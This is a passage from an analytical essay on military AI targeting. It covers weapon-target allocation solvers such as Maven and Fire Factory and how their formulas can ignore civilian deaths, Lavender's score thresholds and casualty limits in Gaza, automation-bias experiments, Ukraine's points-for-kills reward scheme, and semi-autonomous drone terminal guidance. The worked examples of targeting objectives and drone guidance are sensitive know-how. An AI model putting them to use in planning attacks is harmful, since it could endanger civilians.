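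According to CSIS, an algorithm in Maven Smart System proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets, which users then compare by time, distance and fuel. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, an annotated transcript of a talk by the Pentagon's Cameron Stanley, also lists munitions and how well an option matches the commander's attack guidance. It describes the criteria as configurable, which would make them operating settings too. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* adds the location of friendly forces.

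Ranking the options for one target is easier than assigning weapons across many targets. In the worked example, A would top the list for both targets, but it can only go to one. An officer who always took the top option would give A to whichever target came up first. Public accounts don't show whether Maven also works out assignments for several targets together.

The US Air Force has been more open about an experiment it held in Las Vegas in July 2025. Six companies and a team of Air Force engineers had two weeks to write software that ranks the available weapons for a target. One participant said the task took crews about ten minutes without the software. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

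That is about 300 solutions per problem, far more than anyone can read, so in practice the ranking determines which ones a person considers. For one company, only about 70% of the recommendations were viable, though the colonel in charge said a single fix would have raised this above 90%. If the unworkable options were spread evenly through the list, the top three would include at least one unworkable option about two times in three. The colonel also said the software's error rates were similar to people's, which is a good result for two weeks' work.

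The Japan Times (2023) reported that an Israeli tool called Fire Factory uses data about military-approved targets to calculate munition loads, assign thousands of targets to aircraft and drones, and propose a schedule. An Israeli military official said human operators vet and approve each target and raid plan.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (Mimran and Dahan, 2024) places Fire Factory slightly earlier in the process. It describes the system as combining target development with the next phase, in which staff match weapons to targets. If this is right, Fire Factory may influence what the army attacks as well as how. The paper also describes Fire Weaver, a product of the Israeli company Rafael, which selects the best shooter for each target by location, line of sight, effectiveness and available ammunition.

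### What the textbook formula leaves out

The textbook formula treats weapons as free. Using another weapon can lower the total it minimizes but never raise it, so nothing in the formula favors saving weapons for later. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told Congress that firing a multi-million-dollar missile at a $20,000 drone is "a losing equation". Stanley also said the Iran war had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

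Developers can fix this by adding a penalty for each weapon, as *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) does. In the original example, B removes only 3 from the total. If the penalty for firing it is 4 in the same units, the solver should leave B unused.

The textbook formula also omits civilian deaths. Suppose that sending B to the second target would kill two civilians on average, and that no other pairing would kill any. The plan the formula ranks best, which leaves 5.0, would then kill two civilians on average, while the swap would leave 6.8 and kill none.

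One option is a hard limit, which rules out any plan expected to kill more than a set number of civilians. The solver returns the swap if the limit is one, but if the limit is five it returns the plan that kills two, because deaths within the limit don't affect the ranking. It will accept all five deaths for the slightest military gain, even though whoever set the limit may have intended it as a last resort. A no-strike list is the strictest kind of limit, since it rules out any attack on the places it names, but it doesn't protect a school that nobody has listed.

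Developers can instead add a penalty for each expected death. With a penalty of *w* per death, the first plan scores 5.0 + 2*w*, so the solver prefers the swap once *w* is above 0.9. Every death then counts, including the first. But somebody has to state how much destruction is worth a life, and the penalty sets no ceiling on deaths. Suppose *w* is 5, so the solver easily prefers the swap. If officers under pressure to produce results then multiply all the target values by ten, the first plan scores 50 + 10 = 60 and the swap scores 68. The solver now picks the first plan, which kills two people, although nobody has changed the penalty for a death.

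In the third approach, the software does not account for civilian harm, and people check the plan afterwards, as military lawyers do in the American procedure. Mimran and Dahan describe an Israeli target room where legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers review each suggestion.

People can weigh facts that no formula includes, which is a strong reason to keep this review whatever the software does. But a reviewer who sees only the solver's first choice will ask whether two deaths are acceptable for that attack, and may never learn that another plan would have killed nobody and done almost as much damage. Mimran and Dahan note that the law requires "constant care" to spare civilians, which is hard to exercise without seeing the alternatives. The best arrangement is probably a low hard limit on deaths, a penalty for every death below that limit, and a reviewer who sees the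 expected harm of several plans side by side.

Outsiders can't tell which approach the real tools take. DefenseScoop says officers consider risk to civilians when choosing a weapon, but doesn't say whether the companies' rankings included it. Mimran and Dahan write that Fire Weaver is meant to minimise collateral damage, but don't explain how.

### Optimising without acting

This formula is proof that people deliberately write destruction into software. The solver is also more like an agent than a detector or a map is. It compares possible actions by their predicted effects and returns the best one, and if somebody enters new probabilities, it returns a different plan without retraining.

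But the solver compares only the effects of the weapons in its model, and it has no information about the effects of its own output. Suppose a clerk starts mistakenly swapping A and B in every order. An agent trying to destroy as much as possible would learn to swap A and B in the plan it prints, so that the clerk's mistake would reverse the swap, just as the mouse on the icy floor in the first section learned to set off to the left to land on the right. The solver would keep printing the original plan, and the attacks would keep leaving 6.8 instead of 5.0.

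The same program could help to find a lost hiker. V_i would be the probability that the hiker is in area *i*, p_ij would be the probability that search team *j* would find the hiker there, and the total would be the probability that no team finds the hiker. The combat objective therefore comes from the numbers people enter. The program can still do harm, because once people have entered real targets and weapons, it is optimising an attack.

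People say a chess program is trying to win, even though it also just searches and prints moves. But unlike a single-round solver, it receives the new position after every move and keeps steering the game towards a win. The solver stops when it has an answer. It doesn't check whether anyone followed the plan or look for more weapons, and if the commander cuts a target's value to zero, the next plan leaves that target out.

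The shoot-look-shoot version is closer to the chess program, because it observes which targets survived and plans again. People still supply the target values and usually the probabilities, and someone else has to fire. If developers also let it learn the probabilities from its own results and send the orders itself, it would pass the test for agency, and the commander's target values would define its combat goal.

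Parts of that loop already exist. According to Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Palantir can automate elements of its platform so that once a person approves a target, the system connects the sensor to the weapon. A solver in such a system would still only produce a plan, but the weapon might fire without anyone looking at the plan first.

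## What people decide: thresholds, casualty limits, approval and rewards

A score or ranked plan can cause harm only after people decide how to use it. They choose how high a score must be to act on it, which kinds of people and buildings an army may attack, how many civilians it may kill in a strike, how carefully someone checks each name, and how many strikes commanders expect in a day. The testimony from Gaza is the most detailed public record of these choices. Officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described what happened when the Israeli army changed these choices while using much the same software.

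### Who counts as a target

Before October 2023, the Israeli army used the term "human target" only for senior operatives, whom it could kill at home even with civilians nearby. For each one, an officer had to cross-check the evidence of his rank, then find out where he lived and when he was home. After the Hamas attack, the army put every member of Hamas's military wing in this category. The list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, far too many for the old procedure, and the officers said this was why the army turned to automation. If they are right, the policy change created the need for Lavender's ratings.

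The army also changed the score cut-off. B., the senior officer quoted earlier, said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". The phone repairer from the earlier example could therefore be added to the list overnight, even though the rating had not changed. When the army defined an operative more broadly, the software began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

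Sometimes the demand for strikes was enough to put people in danger. One officer, on his own initiative, added about 1,200 people to the tracking programs in a day. The only reason he gave was that the number of attacks had fallen. He later called it "a serious decision" and said that people at high levels didn't make such decisions.

The price of bombs also affected who was killed. Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs on junior operatives, to save the expensive ones. A junior operative was therefore fairly safe in a tower block, where killing him would have taken a precise "floor bomb" that the army didn't want to use on him, but in a three-storey building he could be killed along with everyone else inside.

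The IDF replies that unguided bombs are standard in developed armies, that its aircraft calculate the release point precisely, and that the clear majority of its munitions were guided. US intelligence estimates reported by CNN in December 2023 put the unguided share at about 45%. The army and the officers could both be right, because the officers were describing only strikes on junior men.

### How many civilians a strike may kill

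One officer said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed itself to kill up to 15 civilians for each junior operative Lavender had marked. Another put the limit at 20. The army had previously accepted no civilian deaths in attacks on low-ranking militants. B. recalled that the limit started at 15, fell to five after a week and later rose again. The limit was much higher for senior commanders. One officer said the army accepted about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade.

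The New York Times later reported a similar limit in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), which describes an order that Israel's military leaders issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023. The order let mid-ranking officers strike a wide range of military targets even if up to 20 civilians might die, according to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. The Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, so the evidence for the limit no longer depends on +972's six sources. To show the order's effect, the Times used data on 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, according to Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*.

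American limits were much lower. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against ISIS, said in 2021 that the limit was typically zero civilian deaths for a strike on a low-level commander and would have been 30 for one on Osama bin Laden. If the Israeli officers are right, their army accepted at least half as many civilian deaths to kill a junior gunman as the Americans would have accepted to kill bin Laden.

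A higher casualty limit can increase civilian deaths faster than it increases the number of militants an army can attack. In an invented example, 100 junior operatives are at home. Thirty live with four civilians each, 60 live with ten each, and the other ten live with 25 each. With a limit of five, the army may bomb 30 houses and kill 120 civilians. With a limit of 15, it may bomb 90 houses and kill 720. Tripling the limit triples the number of operatives the army can kill but multiplies civilian deaths by six, because the added houses hold more civilians.

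A limit per strike also does little to cap total civilian deaths. If the army had bombed everyone on a list of 37,000, a limit of 15 would have allowed 555,000 civilian deaths, about a quarter of Gaza's population. The real toll was far lower. Gaza's health ministry counted some 15,000 deaths, including militants, in the first six weeks.

The IDF denies that it approves strikes by category and says a commander must weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians. The two accounts may partly describe the same rule. An order that lets a mid-ranking officer risk 20 lives could mean that he must ask a superior before risking more, and he might still have to weigh each strike below that limit. A., who served in a target operation room, did say that officers could act within the limit "even without special permission". But A. also said that in practice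 "the principle of proportionality did not exist", and B. said that in the first week officers didn't really count the people in each house, which, if true, would mean that nobody was doing the weighing the IDF describes.

### Twenty seconds or an hour

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, 20 officers could get through a list of 37,000 names in one 12-hour shift, compared with about five months of daily shifts if they spent an hour on each name.

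Five months is too long in a war, but the army could have assigned more people. About 220 analysts could have spent a full hour on every name within two weeks. Israel's targeting directorate already had hundreds of soldiers and analysts, though they had other work and some may not have been able to judge this kind of evidence.

B.'s workload also suggests that lack of time wasn't the only reason his checks were short. He did "dozens" a day. Even 60 checks of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes, and a ten-hour day would have allowed ten minutes for each. He presumably had other duties, but the army had also decided that junior targets weren't worth more of an officer's time. Another officer defended this decision, saying that with a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it".

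Longer checks could have saved many people. Suppose that 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong, as the army's sample suggested, and that an hour spent checking each name would have exposed half of the errors. The army would have taken 1,850 people off the list in 37,000 hours, or 20 hours for each person removed. Anyone living with them would have been safer too. The 20-second check would have missed nearly all of these errors because it could only catch women listed by mistake.

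### Experiments on automation bias

Officers might also approve bad suggestions even when they have time to check them, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one would check a person's. RUSI lists this bias among the likely reasons for hurried reviews in Gaza, along with pressure for targets and fatigue.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, including the United States. To match the cadets, the public sample included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

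Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

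In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on its advice 9.0% of the time, and cadets did so 3.9% of the time. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill, the figures were about 18% and 8%. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them.

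Skill may explain part of the gap. In practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public got 52% right, about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow advice. But the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain all of it.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure seems to include many rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The researchers analysed about as many rounds as one would expect if they had included every easy round with an AI adviser.

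The public sample came from an earlier experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who gave the same task to 9,000 adults in 2022. They found that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much. Those who knew least were slightly more inclined to reject its advice, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Few were experts, since only 25 answered the factual questions about AI correctly.

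Because these researchers assigned the advice at random, they can show that wrong advice causes mistakes and compare how strongly it affects different groups. But we can't infer from their results how often a targeting cell approves a wrong name. The cadets spent about 12 minutes on the survey for a tiny bonus on their course mark, with no commander pressing them for more targets. In the easier rounds, the picture contained everything they needed to check the advice, whereas hearing a man's voice doesn't help an officer determine whether the man belongs to Hamas. The experiment also couldn't measure what people miss when the software raises no alert.

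Nobody ordered the cadets to accept the advice, either, whereas the officers in Gaza told +972 Magazine that the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's judgment as an order. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that if an army's procedures call for staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the excess trust comes from a decision higher up and not from the operator's bias.

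More accurate software may also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This fits B.'s account that officers checked Lavender's output properly at first and stopped once it seemed to be right most of the time.

People can also die when a crew distrusts a machine. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

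### Rules written for weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets on its own. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before forces use them. Kahn and colleagues still cited the 2023 version in May 2026 as an example of a national policy on human oversight of force.

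Software that only recommends targets doesn't meet this definition, because it doesn't engage anything. The missiles that hit the school in Minab didn't meet it either if, as officials say, people chose the target. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. This definition doesn't specify how the operator must select them, so an officer who accepts a suggestion after 20 seconds has selected the target just as much as one who studied it for a day.

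Lawyers could argue that a recommendation program is part of the weapon system if it connects directly to a launcher. The argument gets stronger as armies automate more of the steps between the recommendation and the launch. It is much weaker for a program that shows a list to an analyst in another building.

There are good reasons not to extend the weapons rules to all such software. A rule that covered every program that informs a strike would also cover weather forecasting software. Wood and colleagues point out that decision aids have their own problems, such as presenting a choice in a way that undermines a person's judgment. The law of war also applies whatever software an army uses. Human Rights Watch bases its criticism of the Israeli tools on that law's duties to distinguish civilians from military targets and to take all feasible precautions.

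By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a declaration on military AI that covers decision aids. It urges states to train the people who use these systems or approve their use, partly to reduce automation bias. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and training doesn't help much if officers are ordered to accept the system's list of targets.

### Ukraine's points for confirmed strikes

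Ukraine's government rewards its military units for hitting Russian targets. Under a scheme called Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints, a unit submits video of a strike and receives points, which it can spend on drones and other equipment in an online market run by Brave1, a government agency for defence technology. The digital ministry launched the scheme in late 2024, according to Illia Kabachynskyi of the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By April 2026 nearly 95% of the units that operate drones had joined, says Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

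By November 2026 Ukraine's National Guard had collected more than 1.7 million points, worth $195 million, according to the state news agency Ukrinform (*Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати*, 2026). A point is therefore worth about $115 of equipment. The table applies this rate to the points Cleave (2026) listed in The Telegraph in January. The figure for immobilising a tank comes from the defence publisher Janes.

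| Result | Points | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Wounding a soldier | 8 | $900 |
| Killing a soldier | 12 | $1,400 |
| Immobilising a tank | 20 | $2,300 |
| Killing a drone operator | 25 | $2,900 |
| Destroying a tank | 40 | $4,600 |
| Destroying a multiple rocket launcher | 50 | $5,700 |
| Capturing a soldier with a drone | 120 | $13,800 |

Published point values for a destroyed tank differ. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put it at eight points in August 2025, while Brave1's director told Janes it was 40. The director is better placed to know, though officials may have changed the value between the two reports.

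AI researchers would call this table a reward function, which is a rule that turns results into a number for somebody to maximise. Here, military units do the maximising. Suppose a drone crew has one drone left, with an even chance of killing a soldier and a one-in-ten chance of destroying a tank. When the scheme began, killing a soldier earned 6 points and destroying a tank earned 40. The expected reward was then 0.5 × 6 = 3 points for attacking the soldier and 0.1 × 40 = 4 for attacking the tank. At 12 points per soldier, attacking him is worth 6, so a crew that wants points will switch to the soldier. (This ignores the points for wounding him or damaging the tank.)

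The ministry made this kind of change deliberately in about October 2025, when it made Russian soldiers a priority and raised the points for killing or seriously wounding them. In March 2026 it counted more than 35,300 killed or seriously wounded, a record for the scheme. "It paid off," said the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, according to The Kyiv Independent. He had said in January that Ukraine aimed to kill 50,000 Russians a month, so the points rewarded each crew for working toward a command objective.

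Officials have since used points to redirect effort. They extended the scheme to snipers, army aviation and the mobile groups that shoot down drones, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. They also planned a multiplier based on strike distance, because two of their aims for 2026 were to cut Russian supply lines and kill drone crews, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage*. In early December 2026 the ministry added points for hitting Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones, Ukrinform reported.

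Rewarding filmed results could easily distort what units do. A crew has a reason to choose targets that will look clear on video, or to hit a wrecked vehicle again in the hope that the strike counts. It earns no points when a supply truck turns back because drones are nearby. Units on a busy part of the front can also earn more points, and so buy more drones, than equally good units on a quiet part.

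There is little public evidence that this happens on a large scale. There is clearer evidence that the scheme makes units compete, since Cleave reports that it ranks about 400 of them on a leaderboard. In an introduction to Cleave's article, The Lowdown blog says that Russian casualties and equipment losses rose by 31% between November and December 2025, and attributes the rise to the competition. But easier targets or more careful record-keeping could explain some of the rise, and the total doesn't show how much.

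Defenders of the scheme argue that it sends equipment to the people who use it best. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, told The Philadelphia Inquirer. Units also choose their own equipment, which should favour models that work at the front. Three of the most successful drone units said the scheme helped them succeed and recruit, although units that do well under it are likely to approve of it.

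The ministry says that equipment bought with points comes on top of its normal deliveries, which partly addresses the concern about units on quiet fronts. Radio Svoboda reports that in June 2026 Fedorov also launched a separate project, called Basic Level, to supply drones to units.

Critics worry that the scheme turns killing into a video game. This is a reasonable fear, though the scheme awards ten times as many points for capturing a soldier as for killing one. The list of points is also public, unlike the threshold for a Lavender rating, so outsiders can see what Ukraine's commanders want and when they change their minds.

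The points affect the crews and not the software that helps them, since Avengers flags a tank however many points it is worth.

### Who decides when approval takes seconds?

People set all these values, so one could conclude that the objectives are entirely human. The best evidence is how the mass bombing of junior operatives in Gaza ended. One officer told +972 Magazine that the army stopped mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, and others mentioned American pressure, but neither explanation involves a change in Lavender.

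Others conclude that human approval had become so brief that the software's output was effectively the decision. Officers said they treated the output "as if it were a human decision", and B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The IDF rejects this and says its regulations don't permit any technology to identify targets in place of people. But in November 2023 it acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

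Kahn and colleagues side with the army on the length of the checks. In a footnote citing The Washington Post, they judge that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. They give little argument for the first claim. The second is compatible with very short checks, because a commander satisfied with 90% accuracy may allow 20-second checks for that reason.

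*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) argues that a person who is formally involved must also be able to understand what the system is doing, monitor it, step in when something goes wrong and answer for the result. An officer who doesn't know why a name is on the target list and has no time to find out can't do most of this.

Armies also have a political reason to keep a person involved. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular military use of AI in each country. A 20-second approval by a person is enough to keep a system formally out of that category.

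If the officers' account is accurate, people decided to kill junior operatives at home on a large scale, and the software's ratings largely determined which individuals the army tried to kill during those weeks. A program that automatically approved every man with a high enough rating would have produced almost the same list. But there would have been no such bombing if nobody had chosen a threshold, allowed attacks on family homes and accepted 15 civilian deaths per strike.

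Picking the names doesn't give Lavender a combat goal, just as picking who goes to war doesn't give a draft lottery one. But having Lavender pick them does affect who should answer for the mistakes. An officer with 20 seconds and no access to the evidence had almost no chance of noticing that a man on the list only repaired phones. The commanders who approved the lists knew from the accuracy check that about one name in ten would be wrong.

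## Drones that complete an attack without a radio link

The systems described so far give people a label, a rating, a map or a plan, whereas an attack drone flies into its target and explodes. A pilot usually steers the drone all the way over a radio link, watching video from its camera. But Ukraine and Russia have both fitted some of their drones with terminal guidance, software that steers the drone automatically in the last part of its flight.

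### Why jamming led to automatic steering

A jammer transmits strong radio noise on the frequencies a drone uses, blocking the pilot's commands and the drone's video. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, reports that Russia uses portable jammers to protect a valuable vehicle or position out to about 200 or 300 metres, and larger ones to disrupt signals over much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with its drones too.

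Portable jammers can cut the link during a drone's final approach. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds, and a pilot who has lost the video can't correct its course. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even a working link may have a delay of two or three seconds, during which a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

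Frontline operators told CSIS that most attacks with small, cheap drones succeed only 10 to 15% of the time. Even highly skilled pilots typically manage 30 to 50%.

Connecting a drone to its pilot by cable is a simpler way around a jammer and needs no AI. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that both sides had trouble getting automatic steering to work at the front in 2024 and early 2025, and put their effort into drones that trail an optical fibre instead. Armies that will accept either solution are probably trying to get past the jammer, and don't particularly want a machine to make the decisions.

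Another reason for Ukraine to automate is that Russia has far more soldiers, a problem that a cable doesn't solve. CSIS found that Ukrainian commanders broadly agree that machines should replace people in direct combat. Software also makes pilots easier to train, because soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in a day or less.

### From lock-on to impact

The pilot usually flies the drone towards the target area and searches the video for something to attack. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed CSIS an example in which the pilot found a moving truck and flipped a switch. A red square then appeared around the truck and the software took control. One algorithm followed the truck in the image while another flew the drone. With some systems, the pilot can still make small corrections if the link is working. If the link fails, the drone continues alone.

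The steering is a feedback loop, which means that the result of each action affects the next one. A helmsman steering for a lighthouse does the same thing. The helmsman sees that the ship is pointing 8 degrees too far to the left, turns it to the right, looks again and corrects whatever error remains. If each correction removes a fraction *k* of the error, then

new error = (1 − *k*) × old error

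With *k* at 0.5, the error shrinks from 8 degrees to 4, then 2, then 1. If a gust pushes the ship off course, the next few corrections reduce that error too, even if the helmsman doesn't know the wind caused it. But if the helmsman turns the wheel much too far, the error grows. With *k* at 2.5, it goes from 8 degrees on one side to 12 on the other, then 18 on the first side and 27 on the other.

In the drone, the error is the difference between its heading and the direction of the object it is following in the image. If the loop can be said to have a goal, it is to keep that error small. The loop does not measure whether the truck is a launcher or whether destroying it would help anyone.

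The loop measures the distance to whatever patch of the image the software is following, not to the truck itself. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks onto an armoured vehicle, then turns aside at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. The footage doesn't show what went wrong inside the software. But if the tracker slipped from the vehicle to the debris, the loop could have worked correctly and kept the error on the screen small until impact.

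### How often the drones hit

CSIS reports that automatic navigation raises a drone's success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It says this makes success three to four times more likely, though its ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times. It also says that an attack may now take one or two drones instead of eight or nine. That fits the percentages, since one success takes about eight drones on average at a 12% success rate and 1.3 at 75%.

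Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these rates. The rates come from these interviews rather than from a published count of launches and hits, and the companies sell the software.

People closer to the front have been less enthusiastic. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw", according to the Institute for the Study of War. He said it normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but that small quadcopters often failed to get within range of a target, had trouble following moving ones, and carried cameras that couldn't recognise a target from 500 metres away. CSIS, however, puts the average recognition range in combat at one kilometre.

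Andreasen, the American warrant officer who worked with the assistance mission for Ukraine, writes for the Modern War Institute that experienced pilots often choose to fly the final attack by hand and destroy more targets that way, because they can pick the exact point to hit, deal with a partly hidden target and notice when the software has locked onto the wrong thing. This is odd if the software succeeds 70 to 80% of the time and skilled pilots at most half the time.

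The two rates may differ because they cover different attacks. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, jamming and breakdowns stop 60 before the pilot can lock on, and the software guides 75% of the other 40 to a hit. The manufacturer could honestly report a success rate of 75%, while the unit's commander would see 30 hits from 100 drones.

The two rates may also measure different results. CSIS notes that automatic steering usually gets a drone to the tank but not to its weakest point, so the tank may survive. In a hypothetical example, a skilled pilot hits the tank in 45% of attacks, and 80% of those hits destroy it. The software hits in 75% of attacks, but only 40% of those hits destroy the tank. Over 100 attacks, the pilot destroys 36 tanks and the software destroys 30.

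*Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports, using data from the British military broadcaster BFBS, that AI-assisted targeting can make inexperienced operators up to four times more effective. If a beginner succeeds 10 to 15% of the time, a fourfold improvement would raise that to 40 to 60%, about the same as a highly skilled pilot flying by hand. The official claims and the pilots' preferences are therefore probably compatible, since the software is most useful to someone with little training and a failing link and least useful to an expert with a clear picture.

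It is also hard to tell how many drones can complete an attack without a radio link. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it contracted for that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side had used AI drones at scale. By 2026 Ukrainian units were using more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, and more than 200 companies were making AI-enabled drones, according to *Smart weapons* by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have these functions.

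A count of 70 systems doesn't show what share of drones carry one. The best recent evidence is a New York Times article, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, which reports that drones under full human control still far outnumber semi-autonomous ones and cause most battlefield wounds.

### Drones that choose their own targets

In all these cases a person chose the target. A drone that searches an area and picks its own target is different, even if the last ten seconds of its flight look the same. Under the US weapons directive, the first kind would normally count as semi-autonomous and the second as autonomous.

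Such a drone needs a detector like the one that labelled the truck, and a rule for deciding which detection to attack. The detector's false alarms become much more dangerous without an analyst, who could dismiss each one in seconds. Suppose a drone flies along a road with one launcher and 50 other vehicles in random order. Its detector recognises the launcher 70% of the time and mistakes any other vehicle for one 2% of the time. If the drone attacks the first vehicle it flags, it will hit the launcher in 44% of flights and the wrong vehicle in 45%. In the other 11%, it flags nothing.

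The Institute for the Study of War collected reports from May 2025 of such drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine. A Ukrainian expert on electronic warfare described a Russian drone that detects, classifies and selects targets without an operator authorising the strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day, in test groups of two to six. The same month Mykhailo Fedorov, now Ukraine's defence minister, announced a "mothership" drone that could find and identify targets by itself and strike them with two smaller drones up to 300 kilometres away.

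Both reports have weaknesses. The first describes an enemy's weapon. Parts like a camera and a video processor show that a drone could run such software, but not how it chose anything. The second is a government's announcement of its own product. The Institute for the Study of War considered it unclear how autonomous either system was, since both were still in testing.

Some claims fall between the two categories. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports Ukraine's claim that when drones attacking Russian aircraft lost their signal, AI located the targets and completed the strikes. If people had already chosen the airfield and the type of aircraft, the software only had to find aircraft of that type at that airfield. This is more than following a truck a pilot has clicked on, but much less than searching a road for targets.

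CSIS said in 2025 that full autonomy, meaning the ability to accomplish goals with little or no supervision in complex conditions, was not yet present on the battlefield. Some companies were working towards it. The Fourth Law planned to automate five tasks in order: steering in the last stretch, dropping bombs, recognising targets, navigating without GPS, and taking off and landing. The company hoped that once the first three steps were in place, a pilot would only have to launch the drone and mark a point on the map.

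Later reports describe progress but don't show that anyone has reached that point. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting, says both armies are fielding drones that can increasingly fly, hunt and strike with little human control. But the New York Times text in the AI Incident Database adds that no publicly known drone in the war automates every step of a mission. Andreasen (2026) calls drones that search, select and attack on their own "uncommon", which doesn't rule out that some exist.

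*Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), published in September by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, reported that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. But a Radio Svoboda article is headlined "Found it, hit it. Already without an operator," and quotes an enthusiast who says that the AI can see a target from a kilometre away when the person cannot. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, has warned that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, which implies that it wasn't doing so yet. Some units now routinely use drones that finish an attack on a target someone has chosen. Drones that choose their own targets are probably in use in small numbers, mostly as experiments.

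The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging a target. This is hard to reconcile with Fedorov's description of the mothership, unless approving a mission before launch counts as that decision. A person who approves a search of one stretch of road for one kind of vehicle makes a real decision, but doesn't choose the particular vehicle that the drone hits.

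### Feedback and purpose

Engineers were thinking about purposeful weapons long before drones had cameras. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Wiener and Bigelow wrote a famous paper about purpose with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, which Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces to this work.

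*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls active behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a goal. It defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A clock doesn't meet this definition, although somebody made it for a purpose, because its movement isn't directed towards any particular final condition. Neither does a gun, since people can fire it at random. But a torpedo that seeks its target is "intrinsically purposeful", because signals from the target keep correcting its course.

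On this view, a jammed drone is like a thrown stone unless it has guidance software, which makes it like the torpedo. The pilot corrects the drone's course by watching the screen and moving the stick while the link works, and the software takes over when the link fails.

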